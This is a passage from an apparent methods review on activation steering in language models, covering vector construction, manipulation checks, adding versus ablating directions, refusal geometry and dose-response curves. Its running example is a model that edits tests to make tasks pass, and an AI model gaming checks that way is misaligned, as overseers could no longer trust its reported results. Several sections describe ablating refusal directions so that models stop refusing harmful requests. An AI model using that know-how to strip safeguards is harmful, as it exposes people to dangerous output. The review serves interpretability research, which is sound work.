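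*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text, and steering the model to write about it. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Prompting steered best, followed by retraining the weights. The difference of means was among the best methods at detection but steered much less well. Probes detected concepts about as well but were among the worst at steering, as the example with noise would predict. Sparse autoencoder features did poorly on both tasks.

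Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction on examples, for both detection and steering. It steered more than twice as well as the difference of means, although both methods add one vector at one layer. The weak result for the difference of means therefore came from how that method chooses its vector, and doesn't show that adding a single vector is a weak way to steer.

The result for sparse autoencoders also depended on how researchers chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that Wu and colleagues used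 as a reference, though still not as well as prompting. Part of the gain may have come from fairer or easier conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used one strength for all, and prompting also did better with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. But features scored nearly as well as prompts on the rating for the concept alone, which is the one that depends on the label being right.

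Most of this evidence concerns topics, which are easier to label and to spot in an answer than a psychological construct such as calm. For a psychological construct, the difference of means over matched texts is still a good default, because the researcher can read every difference that goes into it. It is harder to work out what a finished vector contains by decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (2024) gives two reasons. A difference between two averages is unlike the activations that the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct, and it can contain a negative amount of a feature, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot represent.

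### A worked example: persona vectors

The persona-vectors pipeline, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025, automates the whole sequence. For calm, it would run like this:

1. The researcher writes the name of the trait and a short description of it.
2. A language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts ("stay calm and unhurried" against "be agitated and impatient"), 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and instructions for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
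3. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. A second language model, the judge, scores the answers. The pipeline discards answers that don't match their prompt, such as an agitated answer to a calm prompt.
5. For each layer, the pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and computes the difference of means.
6. The researcher adds each layer's vector while the model answers the other half of the questions with no system prompt, and keeps the layer where the judge's scores rise most.

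Discarding the mismatched answers helps because a model told to be agitated doesn't always comply. But it also makes the vector depend on how the judge scores calm. If the judge wrongly scores polite answers as calm, the answers kept as calm will be polite ones.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran this kind of pipeline on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it, and steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called most of the rest intractable. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. They could not classify the remaining trait, "evil", in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the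 evil answers, which left nothing to average into a vector. A vector from a retrained version of the same model worked when they added it to the original.

Both models already showed "emotional containment", which is close to calm, without steering. In the calm experiment, adding a calm vector to such a model can therefore raise the judge's score only a little, so the check would seem to fail even if the direction were right. The researcher could steer towards agitation and see whether rule-breaking rises.

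Zeng and colleagues also had to validate their judge, because gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the models under study. They had it score the steered answers of a third model and compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini, which Chen and colleagues had checked against human ratings. The two judges gave similar curves for the three traits tested. This comparison can't show whether gpt-oss-20b scores its own writing differently.

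### Choosing the layer

The pipeline picks the layer by steering at each one, because the best layer for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. This takes many more runs than training a probe at every layer and choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate. Late in the model, a probe may clearly detect that a text is calm, but few layers remain to act on an added vector. The activations there may also hold a record of calm words already written, which other parts of the model no longer use. In AxBench, the difference of means detected concepts in Gemma 2 9B nearly as well at a late layer as at a middle one, but steered only about half as well there.

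Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compared the two ways of choosing directly. They steered attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention step, so they were choosing among heads as well as layers. For each head, they ran the model on one prompt, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?", and replaced the head's output with the output it gave for "Talk in verse. What is time?". They then measured

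log-probability of the verse answer − log-probability of the prose answer

and ranked the heads by the result. A high score means that changing this head alone pushes the model towards verse. The rival ranking used the accuracy of a probe trained on each head.

Steering Qwen-14B towards refusing requests by adding a difference of means had an average success rate of 0.46 with attention heads chosen by their measured effect, 0.20 with heads chosen by probe accuracy, and 0.25 with random heads. Heads chosen by probe accuracy did better than those chosen by measured effect in two other cases, with success rates of 0.58 against 0.55 for refusal in OLMo-13B and 0.45 against 0.20 for one way of steering Qwen-14B towards verse.

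Most researchers steer the residual stream instead of single attention heads. Cui and Chen also tried the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network, and found that vectors worked there, but less well. Within the residual stream, the choice of layer may matter less than the number of layers suggests. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layers for different traits in Qwen3-8B were close together, and layer 20 was the most common.

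If a researcher tries 30 layers and reports the best result, that result will be partly luck. Cui and Chen chose the layer and the strength on one set of questions and measured the effect on another. Ye and colleagues first reported the best score from each search, then repeated their main comparisons with every setting chosen on separate questions. Using the final token of the prompt still scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than averaging over the answer in all three models. In the calm experiment, the researcher should choose the layer by how well the vector changes calm and fix it before looking at rule-breaking. Choosing the layer where rule-breaking falls furthest would favour any side effect that happens to lower it.

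### The manipulation check

When psychologists check a manipulation, they usually ask participants about the state it was meant to produce, such as how sad they feel after a sad film. In a 2021 review, Chester and Lasko examined 348 manipulations from one year of a leading social psychology journal. Researchers had devised most of them for the study they were running, without validating them first, and only a minority had a pilot test or a manipulation check. Most of the checks were a single question that looked as if it measured the right thing.

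Psychologists also disagree about whether such a question harms the experiment. A participant who has to rate their own sadness may notice it and try to shake it off, or may guess what the experiment is about. Asking at the end avoids this, but by then the sadness may have faded, or the task may have changed it. Testing the manipulation on separate participants avoids both problems, but researchers must then assume that the two groups react alike.

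Researchers can mostly avoid this dilemma with a language model. They can ask about calm in one conversation and measure rule-breaking in another, starting from the same model with the same vector, so the question can't affect the task. But a vector that calms the model in small talk may do less in a long programming task, so it helps to score calm during the task as well, for example from the comments the model writes in its code.

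A good check uses prompts that weren't used to build the vector. Ye and colleagues built each vector from 16 prompts and tested it on other, general questions that didn't mention the target, such as "What supports creativity?" If a calm vector changes answers only to questions like those used to build it, the researcher may have found a direction for the topic of those questions rather than for calm.

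The check also needs a measure other than the behaviour under study, and preferably more than one. A judge can rate the tone of the model's answers. The researcher can also give the model choices that don't depend on tone, such as whether to reply to an insulting email now or tomorrow, and compare the probabilities of the two options. If only the tone changes, the vector may carry a writing style rather than calm. The check should include questions about politeness too, because a vector that raises politeness as much as calm hasn't separated the two.

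Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which condition produced them. Ye and colleagues had annotators label a sample without seeing the source, the layer, the strength or the model, and found that their automatic judge agreed with these labels 87% of the time. A blind judge can still be wrong. In their AxBench tests, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge had given a zero to some answers about the right topic or a closely related one. Researchers should therefore read some of the answers as well as the scores. They should also expect some vectors to fail. In one study of 67 behaviours, only 47 to 52 gave directions that passed validation.

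The check is worthless if the vector was made from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the calm texts include transcripts in which the model politely declines to edit the tests, and the agitated ones include transcripts in which it edits them, the vector will contain whatever separates keeping the rule from breaking it. Adding the vector will then probably reduce rule-breaking whether or not calm has any effect. The same problem arises with a vector built from right and wrong answers to a truthfulness test. A higher score on new questions from that test shows that the vector carries what distinguishes the test's right answers from its wrong ones, but not that the model's honesty changed. Evidence about calm has to come from a vector whose texts contain no rule-breaking or rule-keeping, and which was chosen and validated without reference to either.

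## Adding a direction and removing it test different claims

Once a calm vector has passed its manipulation check, the researcher can test its effect on rule-breaking by adding it to the model's activations or removing it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, but Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that many steering studies mainly run the adding test.

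### The operations

Let h be the activations for one token at one layer, v a direction, and h·v the component of h along v. The table uses lists of three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). It also uses h′ = (1, −2, 4) to represent the activations from a run on a different text.

| Operation | New activations | Result | Component along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | h | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
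| Adding, with α = 3 | h + αv | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 5 |
| Ablating | h − (h·v)v | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Setting the component to c = 1.5 | h + (c − h·v)v | (1.7, 0.6, 0) | 1.5 |
| Replacing everything | h′ | (1, −2, 4) | −1 |
| Replacing only the component | h + (h′·v − h·v)v | (0.2, −1.4, 0) | −1 |

The component starts at 2, so ablation subtracts 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and adding with α = 3 adds (1.8, 2.4, 0).

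Subtracting a fixed multiple of a unit vector v shifts every token's component along v by the same amount, whereas ablation sets every component to zero. For example, subtracting 2v takes a component of 2 to zero but a component of 0.5 to −1.5. Ablation subtracts (x · v)v from each token's activation x, which works only if v has length one. With a raw difference of means of length 5, the formula subtracts 25 times too much.

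Replacing activations with ones from another text has the advantage that the model produced the new values itself. But replacing the whole activation vector carries over everything that differs between the two texts. Replacing only the component along v carries over one number, so it is a better test of that direction.

A researcher can also multiply h by a number, which can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what is already there. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) learned one multiplier for each layer and token position. On two simple tasks, such as choosing between a right and a wrong capital city, the multipliers switched the model's answer about as well as learned additive vectors. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, the multipliers required 912 learned numbers, while the vectors required 1,459,200.

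### Sufficient and necessary

Adding a direction tests sufficiency, meaning whether more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. A positive result shows only that it is enough in the model tested, on the prompts used, with everything else running as usual.

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, but it can show this only on prompts where the direction is active. If the calm direction plays no part in how the model processes a short arithmetic question, removing it there will change nothing, even if it affects the model's behaviour in a frustrating programming task.

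The parts of a model that a behaviour depends on may not be the best places to steer it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of setting each head's output to zero, as well as by the effect of replacing it. When they steered Qwen-14B towards refusing requests by adding a difference of means, the average success rate was 0.27 for heads chosen by the zeroing ranking and 0.46 for heads chosen by the replacement ranking. When they instead overwrote the heads' outputs with an average, the rates were 0.08 and 0.48. The zeroing ranking did better in some cases, including steering towards verse by adding a vector (0.36 against 0.28).

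### Removing to zero or to the average

Zero has no special meaning for the model. Suppose the calm component averages 3 on agitated texts and 5 on calm ones. Setting it to zero would put the model further from calm than agitated texts normally do, rather than making it neutral. A rise in rule-breaking might then come from extreme agitation, or from activations that later layers have never processed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value when ablating whole components of a model.

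Mean ablation sets the component to its average over a set of reference texts, which would be 4 for equal numbers of calm and agitated texts. Later layers can no longer use the component to tell calm from agitation, but its value stays in the ordinary range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes the information that varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant. The choice of reference texts therefore determines what the researcher removes. If all of them are calm, the mean is 5, and the ablation adds calm to most other texts.

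Two alternatives don't use an average value. Resample ablation uses the value from another text chosen at random, so each value is one that the model does produce. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least, so the remaining damage is harder to blame on a badly chosen value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares both with zero and mean ablation.

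In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their mean. It makes sense to run both ablations, and to distrust a finding that a direction is necessary if it appears under only one of them.

### Four patterns of results

When both tests succeed, the direction carries something that the behaviour depends on. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports this pattern for model answers that "derail". Adding the direction was enough to produce derailing. Ablating it cut derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one experiment, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in a repeat with a direction built from the other half of the data. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers, even though it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time.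 Some derailing survived ablation of the original direction, so that direction carries most of the behaviour but probably not all of it.

Sometimes adding a direction changes the behaviour but ablating it doesn't. The model may be compensating for the loss, as with the two eye-movement areas, or several directions may each support part of the behaviour. The vector may also work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, adding calm can lower rule-breaking even if calm has no role in the model's ordinary decisions. Ablating several candidate directions together can help distinguish these explanations, because a backup can't take over if it has been removed too.

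The reverse pattern, where ablating works but adding doesn't, suggests that the behaviour needs the direction along with something else. A model might have to be calm to notice that it is about to break a rule, but being calmer won't help if it never understood the rule. The direction may also play a permissive role, like the songbird's forebrain region. General damage to the model could also explain the pattern, since an ablation that only produced gibberish would lower the rate of many behaviours.

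Either experiment can fail to show an effect because the behaviour is already near its minimum or maximum. If the unsteered model edits the tests in 2% of tasks, adding calm can barely lower that rate, and if it edits them in 98%, removing calm can barely raise it. The construct can also be near a limit, since Zeng and colleagues found models that already showed "emotional containment" without steering. A researcher who wants to run both experiments needs tasks in which the unsteered model breaks the rule some of the time.

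If neither adding nor removing a direction has an effect, the direction may be decodable but unused. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tested this in robot-control models that have to correct their course after an imposed rotation. A probe could read the rotation from the activations at the point where the model determines its next turn. If the model used that direction, adding to it should have produced a larger correction and removing it a smaller one, but both had almost no effect. The study compared this result with 20 random directions of the same size and used the direction that encodes the target's bearing as a positive control. Without such checks, it is hard to tell whether the direction is unused or the intervention is too weak.

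### How many directions serve refusal

Refusal has the longest record of both tests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it reduced their refusals of harmful ones. They called the direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. But they had picked each direction from many candidates because it did well on both tests with a separate set of prompts, so the results show that each model has such a direction, not that it has only one.

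Models have more than one direction that affects refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of directions instead of single ones, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights, and directions throughout the cone affect refusal.

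Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles need not be independent. In the example above, u = (0.8, −0.6, 0) is at right angles to v, so ablating v leaves the component along u at 1. This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens, because later layers compute new activations from the altered ones. When they ablated either of two refusal directions at right angles to each other, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent if ablating either leaves the other equally present at every layer. Several refusal directions met this standard, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

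In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven directions from requests that a model might decline for different reasons, such as harm, missing information or the assumption that the model has a body. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions only partly overlapped. Yet adding any of them made three models refuse more, even when the request was harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused. Some directions made them stress that they weren't human, while others made them express confusion or give moral objections.

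Removing the directions distinguished them better than adding them did. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, roughly 30% to 50% of refusals remained for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or treated the model as human. A direction built from all eleven kinds of refusal affected refusal broadly, so the kinds also share a component. Adding the directions had similar effects partly because Joad and colleagues chose strengths that brought refusal to at least 90%, which left little room for differences. Still, they found much the same trade-off at weaker strengths.

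In the calm experiment, if vectors for calm, politeness and boredom all lower rule-breaking when added, that doesn't show that calm matters more than politeness or boredom.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B has distinct directions for declining for lack of knowledge and for safety refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared two directions for different styles of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. The directions were about 75 degrees apart and behaved differently from each other when added and when ablated.

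In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They called a behaviour t-dimensional if results on both tests improve as more directions are used, up to t, and then level off. With several directions, adding becomes h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, and ablation removes the part of h that lies in the space the directions span. Subtracting the component along each direction gives the same result only if the directions are at right angles, because otherwise it removes their overlap more than once.

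They compared safety refusals with general refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because its prompt says to refuse everything. They used three methods to build sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and counted a test as successful only if the answer was also coherent. Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models. Adding one direction produced nearly the full effect, and ablating one was enough to suppress the behaviour. Several methods found directions that worked, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that no single direction is unique.

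For general refusal, by contrast, ablating even five directions had little effect in Llama, although adding directions worked better with up to about three and then levelled off under one method. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made the answers much less coherent. Ablating the safety directions also had little effect on general refusal. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than five directions capture.

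That conclusion may be too strong, because the safety directions came from the last token of a request and the general ones from the last token of a finished answer, which Ye and colleagues found is usually a worse source. In Llama, ablating the general directions also failed on harmful requests, where ablating one safety direction was enough, so the general directions may have been poor ones. The prompts also differed. A model told to refuse everything may be following an instruction, and removing a refusal direction leaves that instruction in place. Two models are too few to rule out either explanation.

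### Where to intervene

Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer. This is still common practice, and for good reason, since later layers can write the direction back after an ablation at one layer. But it means the two tests differ in more than whether the direction is added or removed. Ablating at layer 15 alone tests whether later layers need the direction as it is represented there. Ablating at every layer tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without ever representing the direction, and it creates many more chances to disturb something else. Wang and colleagues ablated only in the middle layers, which may be another reason why their ablations of general refusal failed.

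The claim also depends on how long an added vector has to persist. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this with vectors for simple word tasks, adding each one at its usual layer and subtracting it again at later ones. If the early layers had quickly turned the vector into a lasting state, subtracting it later would have made little difference, but the experiments gave no evidence of such a state. Another test kept the task the same but changed its output labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. Steering can therefore produce the right answers without recreating the state that normally leads to them.

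A vector's meaning can depend on which tokens it is built from. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one direction from the last token of the user's request and another from the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that follow the request. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary adding test would not have distinguished them.

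Zhao and colleagues separated judging a request harmful from refusing it by appending a question to each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the model should answer "No", which is also how it might begin a refusal. Adding the direction taken from the request pushed the model towards "Certainly", as if it now took the request to be harmful. Adding the direction taken from the end of the prompt still gave "No". The first direction seems to represent a judgement about the request, and the second seems to represent the act of refusing. Testing a calm vector requires a similar question, one that a calm state and a calm writing style would lead the model to answer differently.

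It also matters which tokens receive the vector. Steering only the prompt tests whether changing how the model reads the task, or its state as it starts to answer, is enough to change what follows. Steering every generated token continues the intervention while the model writes, so the vector may act directly on its choice of words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) steered only two tokens at the end of the prompt, in eight models. Subtracting a refusal direction there undid between 41% and 92% of the rise in refusal that some inserted text had caused, and adding it to the original prompt raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points. Since the generated tokens were not steered, the vector must have acted through the model's state before it began to write.

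*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that for other behaviours too, steering only at the start, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. The effect might persist as an internal state, or only through the words generated under steering, which remain in the context. This difference is crucial for a claim about calm. A researcher could test it by deleting those words from the context, or by giving an unsteered model the same words to continue.

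Comparisons between token choices also need to account for strength, because the same multiple can be mild for one choice of tokens and destructive for another. In Gemma, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used maximum multiples of 3 when steering every token, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for either the last prompt token or all generated tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) has a cleaner design that keeps the direction, layer, strength per token and total steering budget fixed and varies only when the model receives the vector.

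## Measuring how behaviour changes with dose

Adding 3 times a steering vector at every token can have as strong an effect as adding 50 times the vector at only one. A researcher therefore needs a common unit of dose before measuring how, for example, rule-breaking changes with the amount of calm steering. They can then measure the behaviour at many doses and plot the results as a dose-response curve.

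### Units

Suppose the calm vector is a difference of means with length 10, and the activations at its layer typically have length 200. The researcher adds half the vector to each token. Different papers would report this same push as different numbers:

| Unit | Reported dose |
|---|---|
| Multiple of the difference of means | 0.5 |
| Multiple of a direction of length one | 5 |
| Fraction of the typical activation size | 0.025 |
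| Centroid units (half the distance between the two averages) | 1 |

The first two are raw coefficients. They are easy to use but hard to compare, because vectors and activations differ in length across layers and models. For example, in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with multiples of the difference of means and varied the number of examples used to compute each vector. With few examples, the target trait peaked at a low multiple, while with more examples it kept growing at higher ones. They conclude that more data allows more aggressive steering. But they also found that the difference of means shrank as they added examples, and a shorter vector needs a larger multiple to push the activations equally far. Part of their finding may therefore come from measuring dose as a raw coefficient.

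Dividing by the activation size removes this problem. The relative dose is

α × (length of the steering vector) / (typical length of the activations at that layer)

and a researcher who reports it should say which tokens the "typical length" covers, since in many models the first token has far larger activations than the rest. Equal relative doses still need not have equal effects. In a blog comparison of three open models, bamdad, in *Same recipe, different curves*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards formal writing. The best dose for Qwen was 0.055 of the activation size, while Llama's was 0.197, about 3.6 times as much. A researcher who tuned the dose on Qwen and reused it on Llama would have given Llama too little.

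Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measure dose in centroid units. One unit is half the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of text that supplied the vector, so adding one unit of calm to activations at the midpoint moves them to the average for calm texts. They introduced the unit because searching in steps of one raw unit is impractical when the best dose is 10,000 raw units. The unit also makes it easier to see when a dose is outside the ordinary range. The best dose for raising openness in Gemma 3 12B was 8 centroid units, which moves activations at the midpoint eight times as far as the average for texts that express openness.

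Researchers can also calibrate a dose against behaviour. *CoBRA* (2025) describes a system in which the user specifies an amount of bias, such as a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the system finds the coefficient that produces it. The system measures bias with classic social-science experiments, such as one in which people choose differently between the same medical programmes when the options describe lives lost instead of lives saved. This kind of calibration is useful only if it relies on a different behaviour from the one under test. For example, a researcher could define one unit of calm as a ten-point rise in the judge's calm score and then measure rule-breaking. The experiment would be circular if the unit were defined by a fall in rule-breaking.

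It is best to report the relative dose along with the lengths of the vector and the activations, so that others can convert it.

### Setting up the sweep

A sweep repeats the experiment at a series of doses, at minimum two. *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of emotional prompts in two small Qwen models, added a "pressure" direction at +4 and −4 and measured the probability that the model chose a shortcut over the proper method on four prompts. It calls this a pilot, which is fair because two doses and a baseline can't show whether the effect is gradual or sudden, or whether 4 is far too weak or past the point where the model breaks down.

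Testing both positive and negative coefficients helps distinguish a direction's specific effect from general disturbance. If the direction carries calm, adding it and subtracting it should move rule-breaking in opposite directions. If both lower rule-breaking, the likely cause is general disturbance, which doesn't depend on the sign. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) searches only ranges of coefficients that run from a negative value to a positive one. Bas and Novak used only positive coefficients, from 1 to 20, so their curves can't show whether subtracting a trait's vector suppresses the trait.

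The number of prompts matters as much as the number of doses. If the unsteered model breaks the rule in 20% of tasks, a sample of 20 tasks can easily give a rate from 5% to 40%, while 200 tasks will usually give one between 14% and 26%. Ten samples from one prompt don't replace ten prompts, because the samples all share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. Using the same prompts at every dose helps because differences among the prompts then cancel when the researcher compares doses.

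Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a vector's effect varied widely between inputs for every behaviour they tested, and that on some inputs the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The average curve can be flat even if the behaviour increases with dose on some prompts and decreases on others, so the researcher should look at the curve for each prompt, or for groups of similar prompts, before averaging.

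When a behaviour has two possible answers, the researcher can avoid sampling noise by asking the model to choose between A and B and reading the probability of each letter. One run per prompt and dose then gives a precise curve, which is enough to find a sensible range of doses. This method measures only the choice of a single token, though.

The upper limit of the sweep depends on coherence. Blas and colleagues raised the dose one unit at a time and stopped when the model's answers became noticeably less fluent than its unsteered ones. Researchers should choose the range, like the layer, before they look at rule-breaking.

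### The log-odds model

In the simplest model of dose, each unit adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the behaviour. Suppose that some later part of the model determines whether to edit the tests by reading the activations h at the steered layer in the way a probe does:

probability of editing = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are the weights and the constant, and the number inside σ is the log-odds. Adding α times the steering vector v changes it to

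w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

so the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the dose times a slope, w · v. The slope is large if the vector points along the weights and zero if it is at right angles to them.

If the baseline is 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.39. With a slope of 1.2, a dose of 1 raises the log-odds to −0.19, or a probability of 45%. A dose of 2 gives log-odds of 1.01 and a probability of 73%, and a dose of −1 gives −2.59 and 7%. Each unit of dose multiplies the odds by about 3.3. The table applies the same slope to three baselines.

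| Baseline | Dose −1 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | 7% | 45% | 73% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 99% |

A dose of 1 raises the rate of the behaviour by 25 percentage points in the second row and by about 7 in the third, although it changes the log-odds by the same amount in both. Someone who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that the vector affects the behaviour in the second row much more strongly. Near a ceiling, a dose that lowers the rate is more informative. In the third row, a dose of −1 lowers it by 17 points.

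A calm vector that lowers rule-breaking by 25 percentage points and flattery by 7 doesn't necessarily have a stronger effect on rule-breaking. To compare the effects, the researcher should fit a slope in log-odds for each behaviour. Slopes alone can also mislead, because a vector that raises a behaviour from 0.1% to 0.33% has a slope of 1.2, yet for most purposes the change is too small to matter. A paper should therefore report both the slope and the raw rates.

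If the model breaks the rule in none or all of the tasks, the observed log-odds are infinite, even though the true rate may be less extreme. With no violations in 200 tasks, for example, the true rate could easily be 1%. Logistic regression handles such results without any adjustment because it fits the curve to the counts.

Averaging over prompts can make a vector look weaker than it is. Suppose half the prompts have a baseline of 5% and half have one of 95%, so the average is 50%. If each unit of dose adds 1.2 to the log-odds, a dose of 1 raises the first half to 15% and the second to 98%, and the average rises to 57%. If every prompt had started at 50%, the average would have risen to 77%. The vector shifts each prompt's log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but a curve fitted to the averages would have a much shallower slope in the first. Giving each prompt its own baseline in the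 regression removes the problem.

### Prompts and vectors on one scale

Bigelow and colleagues derive the same straight line by assuming that a model's activations are a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, each multiplied by the amount of that concept present. The weights of a readout for one concept then point along that concept's direction d, so steering with d at dose m adds m × (length of d)² to the log-odds. This amount doesn't depend on the prompt, which is why they describe steering as a change in the prior.

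Examples in the prompt supply the evidence, and Bigelow and colleagues assume that later ones count for less. With N examples, the whole model is

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + g·N^k

where b is the unsteered log-odds with no examples, a is the slope for dose, g is the strength of the evidence and k is a number below 1 that makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Fitting the model means estimating those four numbers.

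The formula also gives the point at which the persona becomes more likely than not, which is where the log-odds reach zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1, b = −4, g = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach this point, because the square root of 16 is 4, which cancels b. A dose of 1 reduces the number to 9, and a dose of 2 reduces it to 4. A researcher can therefore express a dose as a number of examples, much as Newsome and colleagues expressed a current as an amount of visual motion.

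The same dose can seem to do little on one prompt and a lot on another, depending on how many examples the prompt contains. In the invented numbers, a dose of 1 raises the probability of the persona from 5% to 12% with one example and from 27% to 50% with nine. Bigelow and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safety, that a model may change abruptly once the examples and the vector together cross the boundary.

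The persona tests on Llama checked three predictions and gave the correlation of 0.98 reported earlier. They covered five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism), with up to 128 examples in each prompt.

- The probability of persona-matching answers should follow an S-shaped curve as N^k grows. It did, and steering moved the curve sideways, so that a positive dose reached the same probability with fewer examples.
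- With the prompt fixed, the probability should follow an S-shaped curve as the dose grows. It did, for doses between −3 and 3 on the three darker personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilist ones.
- The model should predict how many examples it takes to reach the crossover at each dose. Predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97.

Similar patterns appeared in a task without personas, whose examples had swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. Bigelow and colleagues also ran the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

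This is good evidence that prompts and vectors trade off smoothly, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the equation. Bigelow and colleagues limited the main analysis to doses over which the behaviour changed in only one direction, because larger doses push the activations outside the range where the theory applies. Many S-shaped formulas would correlate highly with the data over such a range. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the model to averages, and report that it fits these better than the raw data. This matters because the theory predicts the same shift in log-odds on every prompt, while Tan and colleagues found effects that differed between prompts and sometimes reversed. The theory is compatible with these findings if only part of the vector lies along the concept's direction and the rest interacts with each prompt's content.

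The account also has limits. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, but nobody has explained why. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that the researchers' own method of building vectors fails in those models.

### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

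Under the log-odds model, the curve relating behaviour to dose should rise smoothly throughout the usable range. Blas and colleagues looked for such curves in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built a vector for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using 1,000 short first-person statements per trait, and tried a range of doses at every layer. They measured the effects with a 120-item questionnaire, adapted from the IPIP-NEO-120 used with people, and with open-ended scenarios that asked what the model would do, scoring both from 1 to 5.

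For each trait and direction in 13 of the models (the smallest Gemma gave almost no valid results), they then took the best layer and measured the effect of ten evenly spaced doses from zero up to the best dose. They fitted a straight line to each of the resulting 130 curves and computed R², the share of the variation that the line explains. It was at least 0.95 for 48% of the curves, at least 0.85 for 89% and at least 0.75 for 96%. The study of 67 behaviours mentioned earlier also found near-linear curves.

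These lines come only from the scenarios. On the questionnaire, Blas and colleagues found no clear pattern across layers beyond a few peaks that coincided with those in the scenarios. The same vectors changed what the model said it would do much more regularly than how it rated itself, which is a reason for caution about treating a model's self-report as a measure of its personality.

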